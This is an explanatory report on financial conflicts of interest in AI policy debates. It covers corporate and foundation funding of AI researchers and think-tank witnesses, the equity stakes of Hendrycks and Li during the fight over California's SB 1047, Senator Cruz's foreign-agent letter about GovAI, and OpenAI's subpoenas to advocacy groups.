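The present-harms researchers who criticized Open Philanthropy's network in 2023 also have funders, as do the witnesses who ask Congress not to regulate AI. Some critics say that academics who study the harms of AI depend on technology companies, and others say that the same companies pay for the opposition to regulation. The evidence about the academics comes from surveys of university departments and research papers, while the evidence about opponents of regulation comes mostly from the donor records of think tanks that send witnesses to hearings.

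### Technology companies and university research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked whether each of the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received a grant or award from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted professors as AI ethics researchers if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

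Of the 149 professors whose websites gave enough information to classify them, 77 (52 percent) had received company money. Among AI ethics researchers, 19 of 33 (58 percent) had. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate fellowships and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie to the companies.

Another 16 ethics researchers couldn't be classified because they published too little about their funding. The share of ethics researchers who have taken company money is 39 percent if none of these 16 have and 71 percent if all of them have. The study also acknowledges that four elite universities don't represent academics in general.

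Its figures suggest that companies funded AI professors generally, and give little support to the idea that they single out ethics researchers. Among professors who work on AI of any kind, 48 of 83 (58 percent) had received company money, about the same share as among those who wrote about ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that most AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money". That claim goes further than their data, because they counted anyone who had received a single award at any point in their career, even for work unrelated to ethics. They were more careful about motives. Lawsuits had revealed that tobacco companies set money aside for scientists who would testify for them at legislative hearings. No lawsuit had produced similar files from technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that these companies were trying to sway universities. They argued that money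 can shift research without anyone intending it, and they thought most academics were honest.

None of this identifies a conflict of interest in anyone who has testified to Congress about AI. The study counts professors and names no witnesses. It also doesn't separate present-harms researchers from other people who write about AI and society. Stuart Russell's department at Berkeley is one of the four in the study, and a single paper on the social effects of AI would have been enough to classify him as an ethics researcher, although he is best known for warning about catastrophe. Nor is the 58 percent figure evidence against Amba Kak, who testified in 2025 for a nonprofit that refuses company money.

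The study's closest link to Congress is a letter to lawmakers in which Eric Schmidt, then at Google, cited a paper without mentioning that Google had funded it. The study also cites a former Google policy employee who described deliberately using a professor to influence policy. If both accounts are right, Google has used academic work for lobbying, but neither account involves testimony about AI.

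Later studies looked at AI research as a whole. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding of almost 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded 10 percent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while governments and nonprofits had funded 51 percent. The company share peaked at 11 percent in 2020 and fell to 9 percent two years later. These are minimum figures, because they depend mainly on what authors acknowledge. (A German state ministry and the VW Foundation helped pay for the study.)

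About 12 percent of company-funded papers reached high citation rates, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. If committee staff look for experts among widely cited researchers, this gap could lead them to select more researchers with company funding. But companies may also choose to fund researchers who would have been widely cited anyway.

Employment is a closer tie than a grant, and more common. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that almost 28 percent of the papers it examined on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, had at least one author from industry. In 2024 more than a third did. The study treats every such paper as having a conflict of interest. That is reasonable for the paper, but an academic who wrote it with a Google employee may never have received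 money from Google.

People also tend to overstate numbers like these when they repeat them. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 10 of 17 position papers on AI and society in the journals Nature and Science had an author with a tie to a technology company. Gnewuch and colleagues mention a finding that 59 percent of papers on AI ethics "in top AI journals" have such an author. That figure appears to be the same 10 out of 17, but neither Nature nor Science is an AI journal.

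Much of this criticism comes from researchers who want their own field to be more independent. Google sponsored FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in each of its first three years. In a survey of the FAccT community described in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), one participant asked for "stricter funding disclosures for submitted manuscripts". *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites research which found that company influence had caused conflicts of interest in FAccT's peer review, but also a 2005 study in which academics with industry funding published more and could take up more novel topics.

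Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough, and would end or severely limit financial ties between companies and academics. Congress couldn't easily apply that standard to its witnesses. At the four universities, 125 of the 148 professors whose history was known had taken company money or worked for a company at some point. Abdalla and Abdalla also admit that critical research on AI is nearly impossible unless companies give access to systems they treat as trade secrets. A researcher with no company contacts may be more independent but know less about the product.

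### Foundations behind the present-harms groups

The best-known present-harms groups get most of their money from foundations. Kak's employer, the AI Now Institute, took corporate donations before it became an independent organization in mid-2022 but has refused them since. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog's website, lists Microsoft Research and the AI company DeepMind among the institute's past funders. By June 2024 the institute's money came from at most four independent sources: the Ford, Mozilla and Open Society foundations, and two organizations that Pierre Omidyar founded, Luminate and the Omidyar Network.

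The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) has relied on foundation money since the computer scientist Timnit Gebru started it, a year after she was forced out of Google in a dispute over a paper on language models. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* lists Ford, MacArthur, the Kapor Center and Open Society as funders. A Washington Post report quoted in Civic Tech Guide's *DAIR Institute* adds the Rockefeller Foundation and puts the total at $3.7 million. Rockefeller contributed just under $200,000, according to its *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022).

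In 2023, ten foundations jointly pledged to coordinate their AI grants around five priorities that Vice President Kamala Harris announced the same day: protecting democracy and rights, using AI in the public interest, empowering workers, making AI companies more accountable, and supporting international rules. The foundations were Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Open Society, Mozilla, Kapor, Packard, Heising-Simons, the Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund.

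Much of the ten foundations' pledge was probably money they had already committed. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* describes the ten as "collectively contributing more than $200 million", but the Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes $200 million that they had already "invested in this field".

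Six of the ten later joined four other foundations in a larger effort, which the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* describes as a five-year initiative. MacArthur's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* announced some of the first grants in February 2026, including $2 million to AI Now for work on national security. Kak had testified nine months earlier, so that grant can't have paid for her testimony, though MacArthur had funded AI Now before. Another $10 million will go to applicants in an open call, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

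### Is this money different from Open Philanthropy's?

The selection effect is much the same here, because a foundation that wants companies held accountable for biased AI will naturally fund researchers who already want that. The MacArthur Foundation says openly that it wants the public and policymakers to understand that "Silicon Valley's vision for AI is not inevitable." That is a view about policy, as is Open Philanthropy's concern about catastrophe.

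AI Now Institute says it does not let funders dictate its research topics or influence its findings, and that most of its funding is not tied to particular projects. RAND and CSET said similar things about Open Philanthropy's grants, and this defense has the same strengths and limits for both camps.

The present-harms groups have the advantage of more funders. AI Now could lose one foundation and carry on, while CSET got nearly all of its money from Open Philanthropy. But foundations that coordinate their grants are less independent of each other. Deborah Raji complained in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that effective altruists were "so homogenous in their ideology" and "much more coordinated" than their critics. The foundations' pledge was an attempt to coordinate more themselves. Civil-rights and consumer groups had already begun to organize. In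 September 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended.

Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies are a bigger difference. Its main donors had invested in Anthropic, and the foundations mentioned no comparable stake in their announcements. Ford's $16 billion endowment probably includes some technology shares, as most large portfolios do, but one company's success affects a diversified endowment far less than it affects an early investor in that company.

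The 2023 pledge had a partisan side that Open Philanthropy's grants mostly lacked. The foundations praised Harris's leadership and adopted the administration's priorities, so a Republican member could reasonably ask whether their grantees were independent of that administration. The foundations' concerns also extended beyond present harms. In the Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, a senior executive hoped to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

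Any selection effect from the foundations' money is also likely to be smaller, because there is less of it. The newer initiative's $500 million averages $100 million a year, split among ten foundations and spread across subjects as varied as education and the arts. Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025.

The funding accusation against these groups is also much less developed. InfluenceWatch lists AI Now's funders, and the list matches what AI Now says about itself, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. Politico's investigation quoted present-harms researchers at length but did not examine who funded them.

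### Three House Oversight hearings

The accusation that industry pays for opposition to regulation is easiest to test on actual witnesses. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired three hearings on AI at the House Oversight Committee and its technology subcommittee in 2024 and 2025. The witnesses appear in the committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025).

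| Hearing | Republicans' witnesses | Democrats' witness |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2024 | Adam Thierer (R Street Institute), Jennifer Huddleston (Cato Institute), Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute) | Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |
| 5 June 2025 | Yll Bajraktari (Special Competitive Studies Project), Bhavin Shah (Moveworks), Linda Miller (TrackLight), Adam Thierer (R Street Institute) | Bruce Schneier (Harvard Kennedy School) |
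| 17 September 2025 | Kinsey Fabrizio (Consumer Technology Association), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation) | Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |

The March 2024 hearing is the clearest case of organized opposition to AI rules. It examined President Biden's executive order on AI, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law, to make developers report on their new systems. Thierer argued that the order used a law meant to encourage production to restrict it. He asked Congress to rely on existing agencies, override state AI laws, and stop treating AI services as "guilty until proven innocent".

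The committee's choice of witnesses explains much of this without reference to donors. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, pointed out that Republican witnesses at an earlier hearing had praised the same executive order as an important step. For the second hearing, which had "overreach" in its title, the Republicans picked a new panel. Thierer would surely have opposed the order whoever funded him, but he testified because the majority chose him.

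The June 2025 hearing was mostly about how federal agencies use AI, so it is weaker evidence about opposition to regulation. The sharpest conflict-of-interest accusation that day concerned Elon Musk, who wasn't a witness. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Musk could use federal data to improve his own AI system, and moved to subpoena him. Two of the witnesses, Shah and Miller, had founded companies, which was clear from their job titles.

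The two witnesses Republicans invited in September 2025 wanted quite different policies. Fabrizio asked for a ten-year pause on enforcing state and local AI laws. Hammond said that AI might soon speed up its own development, and that the government should monitor the most advanced systems in real time as a matter of national security. His invitation from Republicans is not enough reason to count him as an opponent of AI regulation.

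### Who pays the witnesses' organizations

The accusation is true of Fabrizio, and nobody hides it. The Consumer Technology Association is a trade association, and Fabrizio began by telling the subcommittee that it represents over 1,200 companies. She also said that the law clearly allows AI systems to read and process content without infringing copyright, a position worth a great deal to any member company that trains AI on other people's work. According to Fabrizio, more than 80 percent of the members are start-ups or small and medium-sized businesses, but this doesn't show who pays most of the dues, since a thousand small members could easily contribute less than ten very large ones.

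The R Street Institute is harder to assess because its *About R Street* page names no donors. The page links to the institute's tax filings, but the public versions of these normally leave out donors' names. It also says that R Street accepts no government money "to maintain its independence". Because R Street treats government money as a threat to its independence, it can hardly object to questions about its private money.

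Some of R Street's funders have published their grants, and the largest of these funders are foundations rather than technology companies. Grantable's *R Street Institute* lists $28.3 million from 58 grantmakers between 2018 and 2025. The Hewlett Foundation gave $7.1 million, a quarter of the total, followed by the Knight Foundation with $2.1 million. Heising-Simons, one of the ten foundations in the 2023 pledge, gave $1.35 million. R Street works on energy, elections and criminal justice as well as technology, so many of these grants probably had nothing to do with AI.

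R Street can spend general grants on whatever it likes, including its technology staff. The Hewlett Foundation's *R Street Institute* shows a general grant of $1.25 million awarded on 19 March 2024, two days before Thierer testified against the executive order. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *R Street Institute* dates another general grant to 5 June 2025, the day he testified again. Nothing suggests that either foundation wanted him to oppose AI rules, though an accuser could make the timing sound damning. Hewlett has funded R Street since at least 2020, and Carnegie's description of its grant is mainly about elections.

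These records could still miss a large amount of company money. According to InfluenceWatch, left-leaning foundations supplied 26 percent of R Street's contributions and grants from 2012 to 2017, or 71 percent of its foundation support. Foundations of all kinds therefore supplied about 37 percent, and the other 63 percent came from elsewhere. Technology companies could have given much of that 63 percent or none of it. R Street could settle the question by publishing a list of its donors.

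Thierer did disclose one business connection at the start of his March 2024 testimony, saying that he had recently served on the AI commission of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a prominent business lobby. He didn't say whether the Chamber had paid him.

Brookings publishes far more about its donors than R Street does. Its lists give a range for each donor's contributions, and Brookings (2024) says it prepared its list for late 2023 to comply with the House disclosure rule. The rule covers only government money, but the list includes companies, foundations and individuals. The table compares the six months before the March 2024 hearing with the year to June 2025, using Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) for the later period.

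| Donor to Brookings | July to December 2023 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Google.org | At least $2.25 million | Not listed |
| Amazon | Not listed | $500,000 to $999,999 |
| Meta | $100,000 to $249,999 | $250,000 to $499,999 |
| Microsoft | Not listed | $100,000 to $249,999 |
| Ford Foundation | $500,000 to $999,999 | $500,000 to $999,999 |
| Open Society Foundations | $500,000 to $999,999 | $500,000 to $999,999 |
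| Omidyar Network | $250,000 to $499,999 | $250,000 to $499,999 |
| MacArthur Foundation | $25,000 to $49,999 | $250,000 to $499,999 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $25,000 to $49,999 | Not listed |
| Stand Together Trust | Not listed | $50,000 to $99,999 |

Brookings therefore receives money from nearly every side of the AI debate. Its donors include some of the largest AI developers, the foundations behind the present-harms groups, the nonprofit that places fellows in Congress partly with Open Philanthropy's money, and the Stand Together Trust, which is part of the free-market network around the businessman Charles Koch. In the second half of 2025, when the September hearing took place, MacArthur gave at least $2 million, and Amazon and Google.org each gave between $500,000 and $1 million, according to Brookings (2026). The donor lists don't show how much of this money reached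 the technology center that Turner Lee directs.

The Democrats' witness thus had the best-documented technology funding at the March 2024 hearing. Anyone discounting witnesses with known Google connections would have started with Turner Lee and might not have discounted Thierer, because Brookings publishes its donors and R Street doesn't. The two witnesses also had a funder in common, Hewlett, which gave Brookings between $1 million and $2 million in late 2023. Hewlett had also funded CSET, so its grantees include organizations that have given Congress quite different advice about AI.

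Brookings's donor disclosure also has gaps, because the institution lets some individuals and nonprofits give anonymously, though not companies or governments. One anonymous donor gave at least $2 million in the year to June 2025. The policy might allow a Google founder to give personally without being named, even though Google itself must be.

These figures can't be assumed to apply to Cato, the Abundance Institute or the Foundation for American Innovation just because their witnesses appeared on similar panels. A critic who says a company paid for Huddleston's or Chilson's views would need to identify the company's grant to that witness's organization and its size. When Mace introduced the witnesses at the March 2024 hearing, she told members their titles and employers but nothing about their funders.

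### The accusers and the replies

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, has done much of the work of tracing company money. Its *Working the Refs* (2021) is a searchable list of outside groups that technology companies fund. Such lists can be out of date. The Future of Music Coalition told the project that Google kept naming the coalition in disclosures after the funding ended in 2016. An entry is a reason to ask an organization about its funding, but it doesn't show that a particular witness benefited.

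Google has also made a funding accusation. Abdalla and Abdalla note that it dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability, the Tech Transparency Project's parent organization, because Oracle, a rival with an interest in hurting Google, had funded the research. Google was right that this was a conflict of interest, but by the same reasoning, Google's money is a reason to doubt research that defends Google.

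Think tanks usually reply that donors don't control their scholars. Brookings points to its independence policies, its diverse donors and the donor lists it has published since 1983. The March 2024 hearing offers some evidence for this reply. Mace attacked the executive order by quoting John Villasenor of Brookings, who feared that the order's reporting rules would give foreign spies a "target list" of American AI facilities. The Democrats had chosen Turner Lee, also of Brookings, as a witness. Each party could use a Brookings scholar, which would be odd if donors were setting a single position.

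Having many donors also helps, but only if they want different things. A think tank funded by both Google and Ford can lose either one without closing, but one with 50 donors who all sell AI products could upset all of them with one paper. Brookings has a good case that its donors' interests differ. R Street may have one too, as its 58 known grantmakers include some that favor AI rules, but outsiders can't tell what its other donors want.

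R Street's best defense is that it was founded in June 2012 by people who already believed in free markets and limited government, more than ten years before ChatGPT made AI regulation a major issue in Congress. This is a strong reply to the claim that money changed its staff's minds about regulation. It doesn't address the possibility of a selection effect, because a technology company looking for someone to fund would find an organization with those beliefs very attractive.

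## Professors with stakes in AI companies

A researcher with a grant from an AI company may want to stay on good terms with it. Owning part of the company creates a more direct interest, because a law that raises the company's value also makes the researcher richer, regardless of how the company reacts to their testimony.

Scientists on both sides of the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, had stakes in AI companies. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, supported the bill while he owned part of Gray Swan, an AI security company. He is not a professor but has a doctorate from Berkeley, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). Fei-Fei Li, a computer science professor at Stanford, opposed the bill while building World Labs, an AI start-up. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of World Labs' main investors, also opposed the bill.

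### The fight over SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to run safety tests and limit any risks they found, according to Fortune (2024). The bill would also have required yearly third-party audits, a way to shut models down, and reports of safety incidents, according to the law firm Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill*. Developers whose safeguards fell short of industry practice or government standards could have been liable if their models caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

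Both sides' backers were an issue well before the veto. On 15 July, Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, which opposed the bill, had answered a list of supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things." The article noted that Open Philanthropy funded Hendrycks's center, and it named Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the critics.

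### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of the bill's three co-sponsors. Its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that the group had given technical advice but that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Hendrycks defended the bill online and testified in support of it before the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July 2024.

Gray Swan had not yet launched publicly, so few of the legislators could have known about it unless Hendrycks told them. Under the committee's general rules, the chair asked additional witnesses for their names, organizations and positions on a bill, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), but did not ask about financial interests.

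Gray Swan launched on 16 July. Three days later, the technology publication Pirate Wires (2024) reported that Hendrycks had co-founded the company and could have "a significant conflict of interest". The bill would make developers pay for safety checks, and Gray Swan sold tools that might help with them. Pirate Wires also argued that Hendrycks could gain power over the whole industry if his company's tests became the standard.

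Hendrycks had already replied to similar criticism online. He said auditors would check, as an accounting firm does, whether a developer had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good enough. Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits, and he was not involved in any effort to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would still need test data, which a Gray Swan product called Shade could collect. This is a good answer, because Gray Swan could sell Shade to a developer for its own testing even if someone else did the audit.

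The claim about power over the industry was weaker. Pirate Wires corrected its statement that the bill would let a new state agency designate the auditors. Without official status, Gray Swan would have had to compete for customers like any other company.

On 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said it took no position on SB 1047, would not become a compliance auditor, and did not depend on the bill for its business. But the conflict was real, because a co-founder's shares could have gained value from a bill that his own organization had helped write.

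Hendrycks gave away about $20 million in equity, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported SB 1047. Only part of that value can have depended on the bill, since few companies train models that cost over $100 million. Gray Swan had a contract with the British government for about £129,000. Suppose ten developers had each paid that much every year because of the bill, investors valued the company at ten times its revenue, and Hendrycks owned a fifth of it. Gray Swan's revenue would have risen by about £1.3 million, and Hendrycks would have gained about £2.6 million. Apart from the British contract, the figures in this estimate are invented, but they suggest a gain well below $20 million that would still be large for someone who runs a nonprofit.

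Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan probably doesn't explain his support for SB 1047. His center organized the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, more than a year before the company launched. In a 2023 profile in Time, he called competitive pressures the largest risk factor and hoped that governments or international institutions would deal with them. He also kept supporting the bill after he divested, when he no longer held shares that could gain from it. When Wiener amended it in August, Hendrycks told Pluribus News that it would "drive safety and innovation in frontier models". His continued support is imperfect evidence, because changing sides at that point would have been embarrassing.

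### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Li (2024) argued against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill ...*, published in Fortune on 6 August 2024. She wrote that developers can't predict every use of their models and would become too cautious if they were liable for misuse. She expected the shutdown requirement to discourage programmers from building on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and to deprive universities of models for teaching and research. She also objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

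Neither the op-ed nor the note about its author mentioned World Labs or a16z. Four days earlier, in a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) had also called the bill arbitrary and bad for innovation.

The company was already publicly known, though. Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2024) had written about it in May and, citing Reuters, named a16z as an investor. She also reported that Li had become a scientific partner at Radical Ventures, another investor, in 2023. Fortune's editors could easily have added a disclosure to the op-ed, so they share the blame for the omission. But readers of an op-ed shouldn't have to search the magazine's archive to learn that its author runs an AI company.

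The journalist Garrison Lovely raised the issue in the Jacobin article after the veto. He then wrote in The Guardian that Li had "parroted" a16z's misleading talking points without disclosing that she ran a billion-dollar start-up backed by the firm. The omission is easy to confirm, but "parroted" is too strong, because many opponents made similar arguments and Li's worries about students and university research are what one would expect from a professor.

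Still, a16z had close ties to Li. In *What's In a World?*, Casado and Wang (2024), two of its investors, wrote that the firm had known her for nearly two decades and that she had often advised it on AI. She approached it about the company in 2023, and Martin Casado worked part-time in World Labs' offices. In *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, Brice (2024) called him a "particularly forceful voice" against SB 1047. There is no evidence that he or anyone else at a16z asked Li to write the op-ed. But a founder who may need more money from a firm has a reason to stay on good terms with it, much as a researcher does with a grantmaker.

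Li's possible gain is harder to estimate. The Financial Times reported in July that World Labs was worth more than $1 billion, according to *The ‘godmother of AI’ has a new startup already worth $1 billion*. World Labs wouldn't confirm a valuation when it announced its funding in September, and Li's share of the company isn't public. At a $1 billion valuation, a 10 percent stake would be worth $100 million, five times the estimate for Hendrycks.

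However, the bill mattered less to World Labs than to Gray Swan. World Labs had raised $230 million and had 20 employees, according to Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024). A single model expensive enough to fall under the bill would have used more than 40 percent of that money. The company was therefore unlikely to face the bill's requirements soon, though it might have if it grew. If the veto made World Labs 1 percent more valuable, the hypothetical 10 percent stake would have gained $1 million. The two scientists' gains could have been fairly similar, even though Li's company was probably worth far more.

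It is also harder to show that Li held her view before she had the stake. She was already a known critic of the bill three weeks before the op-ed, but she had approached a16z the year before. Her talks with President Biden about a "moonshot mentality" for AI education and research, which the op-ed mentions, took place over the same year. This timing makes it hard to rule out that the stake influenced her view, but it isn't evidence that it did.

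Some of the op-ed's claims can be checked without knowing who invested in Li's company, World Labs. Li wrote that the original developer would be liable "in the event of misuse", but left out that this applied only to disasters and only when the developer's safeguards were inadequate. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told her that the op-ed didn't fit his understanding of the bill, which would make it misleading if he was right, and that it offered too little by way of an alternative.

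Li kept her stake. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he proposed that she lead a group of researchers to design new guardrails for AI. She took temporary leave from her professorship but continued to oversee Stanford's AI institute, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. In July 2026 she was still chief executive of World Labs, which had just bought the robotics start-up SceniX (Li, Li and Casado, *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, 2026).

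### From the op-ed to Congress

SB 1047 was a state bill, but Li's advice on it soon reached federal lawmakers. On 15 August 2024, eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, wrote to Newsom opposing it, according to a later letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Lovely reports that the eight prominently cited Li's op-ed, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who said that people viewed Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher". Neither the letter to Newsom nor Pelosi's statement mentioned World Labs.

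Li probably didn't change Lofgren's mind. In a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) after the veto, Lofgren said that AI rules should rest on empirical data and that Congress should write them. But the members used Li's academic standing to persuade a governor, and Li's company was relevant to how much weight he should give that standing.

The House disclosure rule doesn't cover op-eds. If Li and Hendrycks had given the same advice at a House hearing on AI regulation, both would have had to answer yes to the fiduciary question, because it covers officers and advisors of organizations with an interest in the subject.

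| Witness | Owns shares? | Answer to the fiduciary question |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks before divesting, as co-founder and "Chief Strategy Advisor" of Gray Swan | Yes | Yes |
| Hendrycks after divesting, as an unpaid adviser | No | Yes |
| Li, as co-founder and head of World Labs | Presumably | Yes |
| An invented professor with $20 million in AI shares but no position at the company | Yes | No |

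The question covers positions but not ownership, so Hendrycks's answer would have been the same before and after he gave up his shares. The hypothetical professor has the largest purely financial interest that the rule would miss.

A "yes" alone would also have told members little. Hendrycks would have had to answer "yes" even without his stake in Gray Swan, because he ran the Center for AI Safety and advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Gray Swan might not have appeared on the House Energy and Commerce Committee's form at all. Members of Lofgren's Science Committee would have seen the names of both Gray Swan and World Labs, but not the size of the stakes or the fact that a16z had invested in World Labs.

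### Disclosure, divestment and stepping back

Li could have disclosed her interest in World Labs in one sentence. Disclosure wouldn't have removed that interest, but readers could have taken it into account. A disclosure has to appear where the expert gives the advice, or most of the audience will miss it.

Divestment removes the prospect of profit, which disclosure can't do. But it came too late for Hendrycks's July testimony, and it didn't end his working relationship with Gray Swan or his wish to see the company succeed. Divestment can also be so expensive that some experts might prefer to stay out of policy debates. Hendrycks had avoided the problem more cheaply at xAI by taking a salary of $1 a year and no equity from the start, and he could have done the same at Gray Swan. Giving up a stake in one company also doesn't rule out a conflict of interest at the next. In November 2024, Fortune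 (2024) reported on his new role as an adviser to Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

Divestment would have made little sense for Li unless she also left World Labs, because as chief executive she would still have had a salary and a duty to the company.

Experts with a stake remove the most bias by staying out of the debate, but lawmakers then lose their advice. If Hendrycks had left the SB 1047 campaign to the other two co-sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, legislators would have heard less from someone who knew the bill unusually well. Li could have stayed silent, but few people were better placed to explain how the bill might affect university research.

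The right remedy depends on how much power the expert has over the result. Disclosure is usually enough for an op-ed writer or a witness, who only gives advice that opponents can answer. Someone who helps write the rules should give up the stake or withdraw. Hendrycks's organization had helped draft SB 1047, so he was right to divest and should have done it before he testified. Li needed only to disclose World Labs in her op-ed, but she needed a stronger safeguard once Newsom asked her to lead work on new guardrails while she was running an AI company.

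## Funding accusations by officials, companies and campaigners since 2024

In 2023, most of the people making funding accusations against catastrophic-risk researchers were journalists and rival academics, who could embarrass a researcher but couldn't force anyone to hand over documents. Since late 2024, a senator, OpenAI, a White House adviser and the Pentagon have made similar accusations, and some of them have real power over the people they accuse.

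Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of catastrophe would distract Congress from regulating AI's present harms, while most of the later accusers want less regulation of AI.

### Ted Cruz and the foreign-agent law

On 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and its incoming chairman, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a UK research nonprofit. He asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups were shaping American AI policy without registering as foreign agents and argued that GovAI should register, according to the committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

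The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other "foreign principal" to register and disclose that work. Violations can bring criminal penalties. Federal prosecutors had charged Sue Mi Terry under the act four months before Cruz wrote.

As examples of GovAI's political work, Cruz said that it was hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute, had commented on proposed federal policies, had sent staff to lobby in Washington, and had spoken at the Senate's AI Insight Forum. The last example is odd because senators themselves organized the forum, which was a series of closed meetings. If speaking there counts against a foreign researcher, accepting an invitation to testify would too.

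As evidence that GovAI was foreign, Cruz noted that its leaders lived in the UK, most of its officers and directors were foreign citizens, and its American branch had only a "virtual office". In the passages the committee published, he named no donor and no payment from a foreign government. The nearest thing to a government tie was GovAI's research collaboration with the British institute. Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024) described his letter as asking whether European governments had tried to unduly influence American law, but he offered little evidence that they had.

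Cruz's legal argument was also muddled. He wrote that GovAI should register because it qualified as the "principal of a foreign agent." But under the law he quoted, the agent registers, and the principal is whoever the agent works for. A lawyer might repair this by arguing that GovAI's American branch was the agent of its British parent, but Cruz didn't make that argument clearly.

He also objected that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. A year earlier, Politico's sources had complained that similar groups ignored such problems.

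GovAI replied that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. Cruz gave the Justice Department until 12 December to produce any registration records and its correspondence with GovAI. The department did not immediately comment.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. Calvin had previously worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. He was now campaigning for SB 53, a new California bill that would require certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

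OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. Encode, which wasn't a party to the case, had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's points. Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics and of implying that Musk secretly funded Encode.

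OpenAI published its nine requests to Encode, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the company, reprinted them in *OpenAI #15*. According to his post, they included requests for records of any donation from Musk, for documents showing "all of ENCODE's funding sources" with the amount and date of each contribution, and for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI.

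Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, received a similar subpoena in Oklahoma. Johnston wrote that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". But he said the company wanted to know about "every congressional office that we spoke to", according to Futurism. For anyone who advises Congress, this demand is more worrying than the question about donors, because a company that knows which offices its critics have visited can send its own lobbyists there.

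In its defense, OpenAI said it wanted to know whether competitors were paying for the criticism. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and that subpoenas were a routine way to get information from a group that had inserted itself into a lawsuit. Ann O'Leary, an attorney for OpenAI, wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

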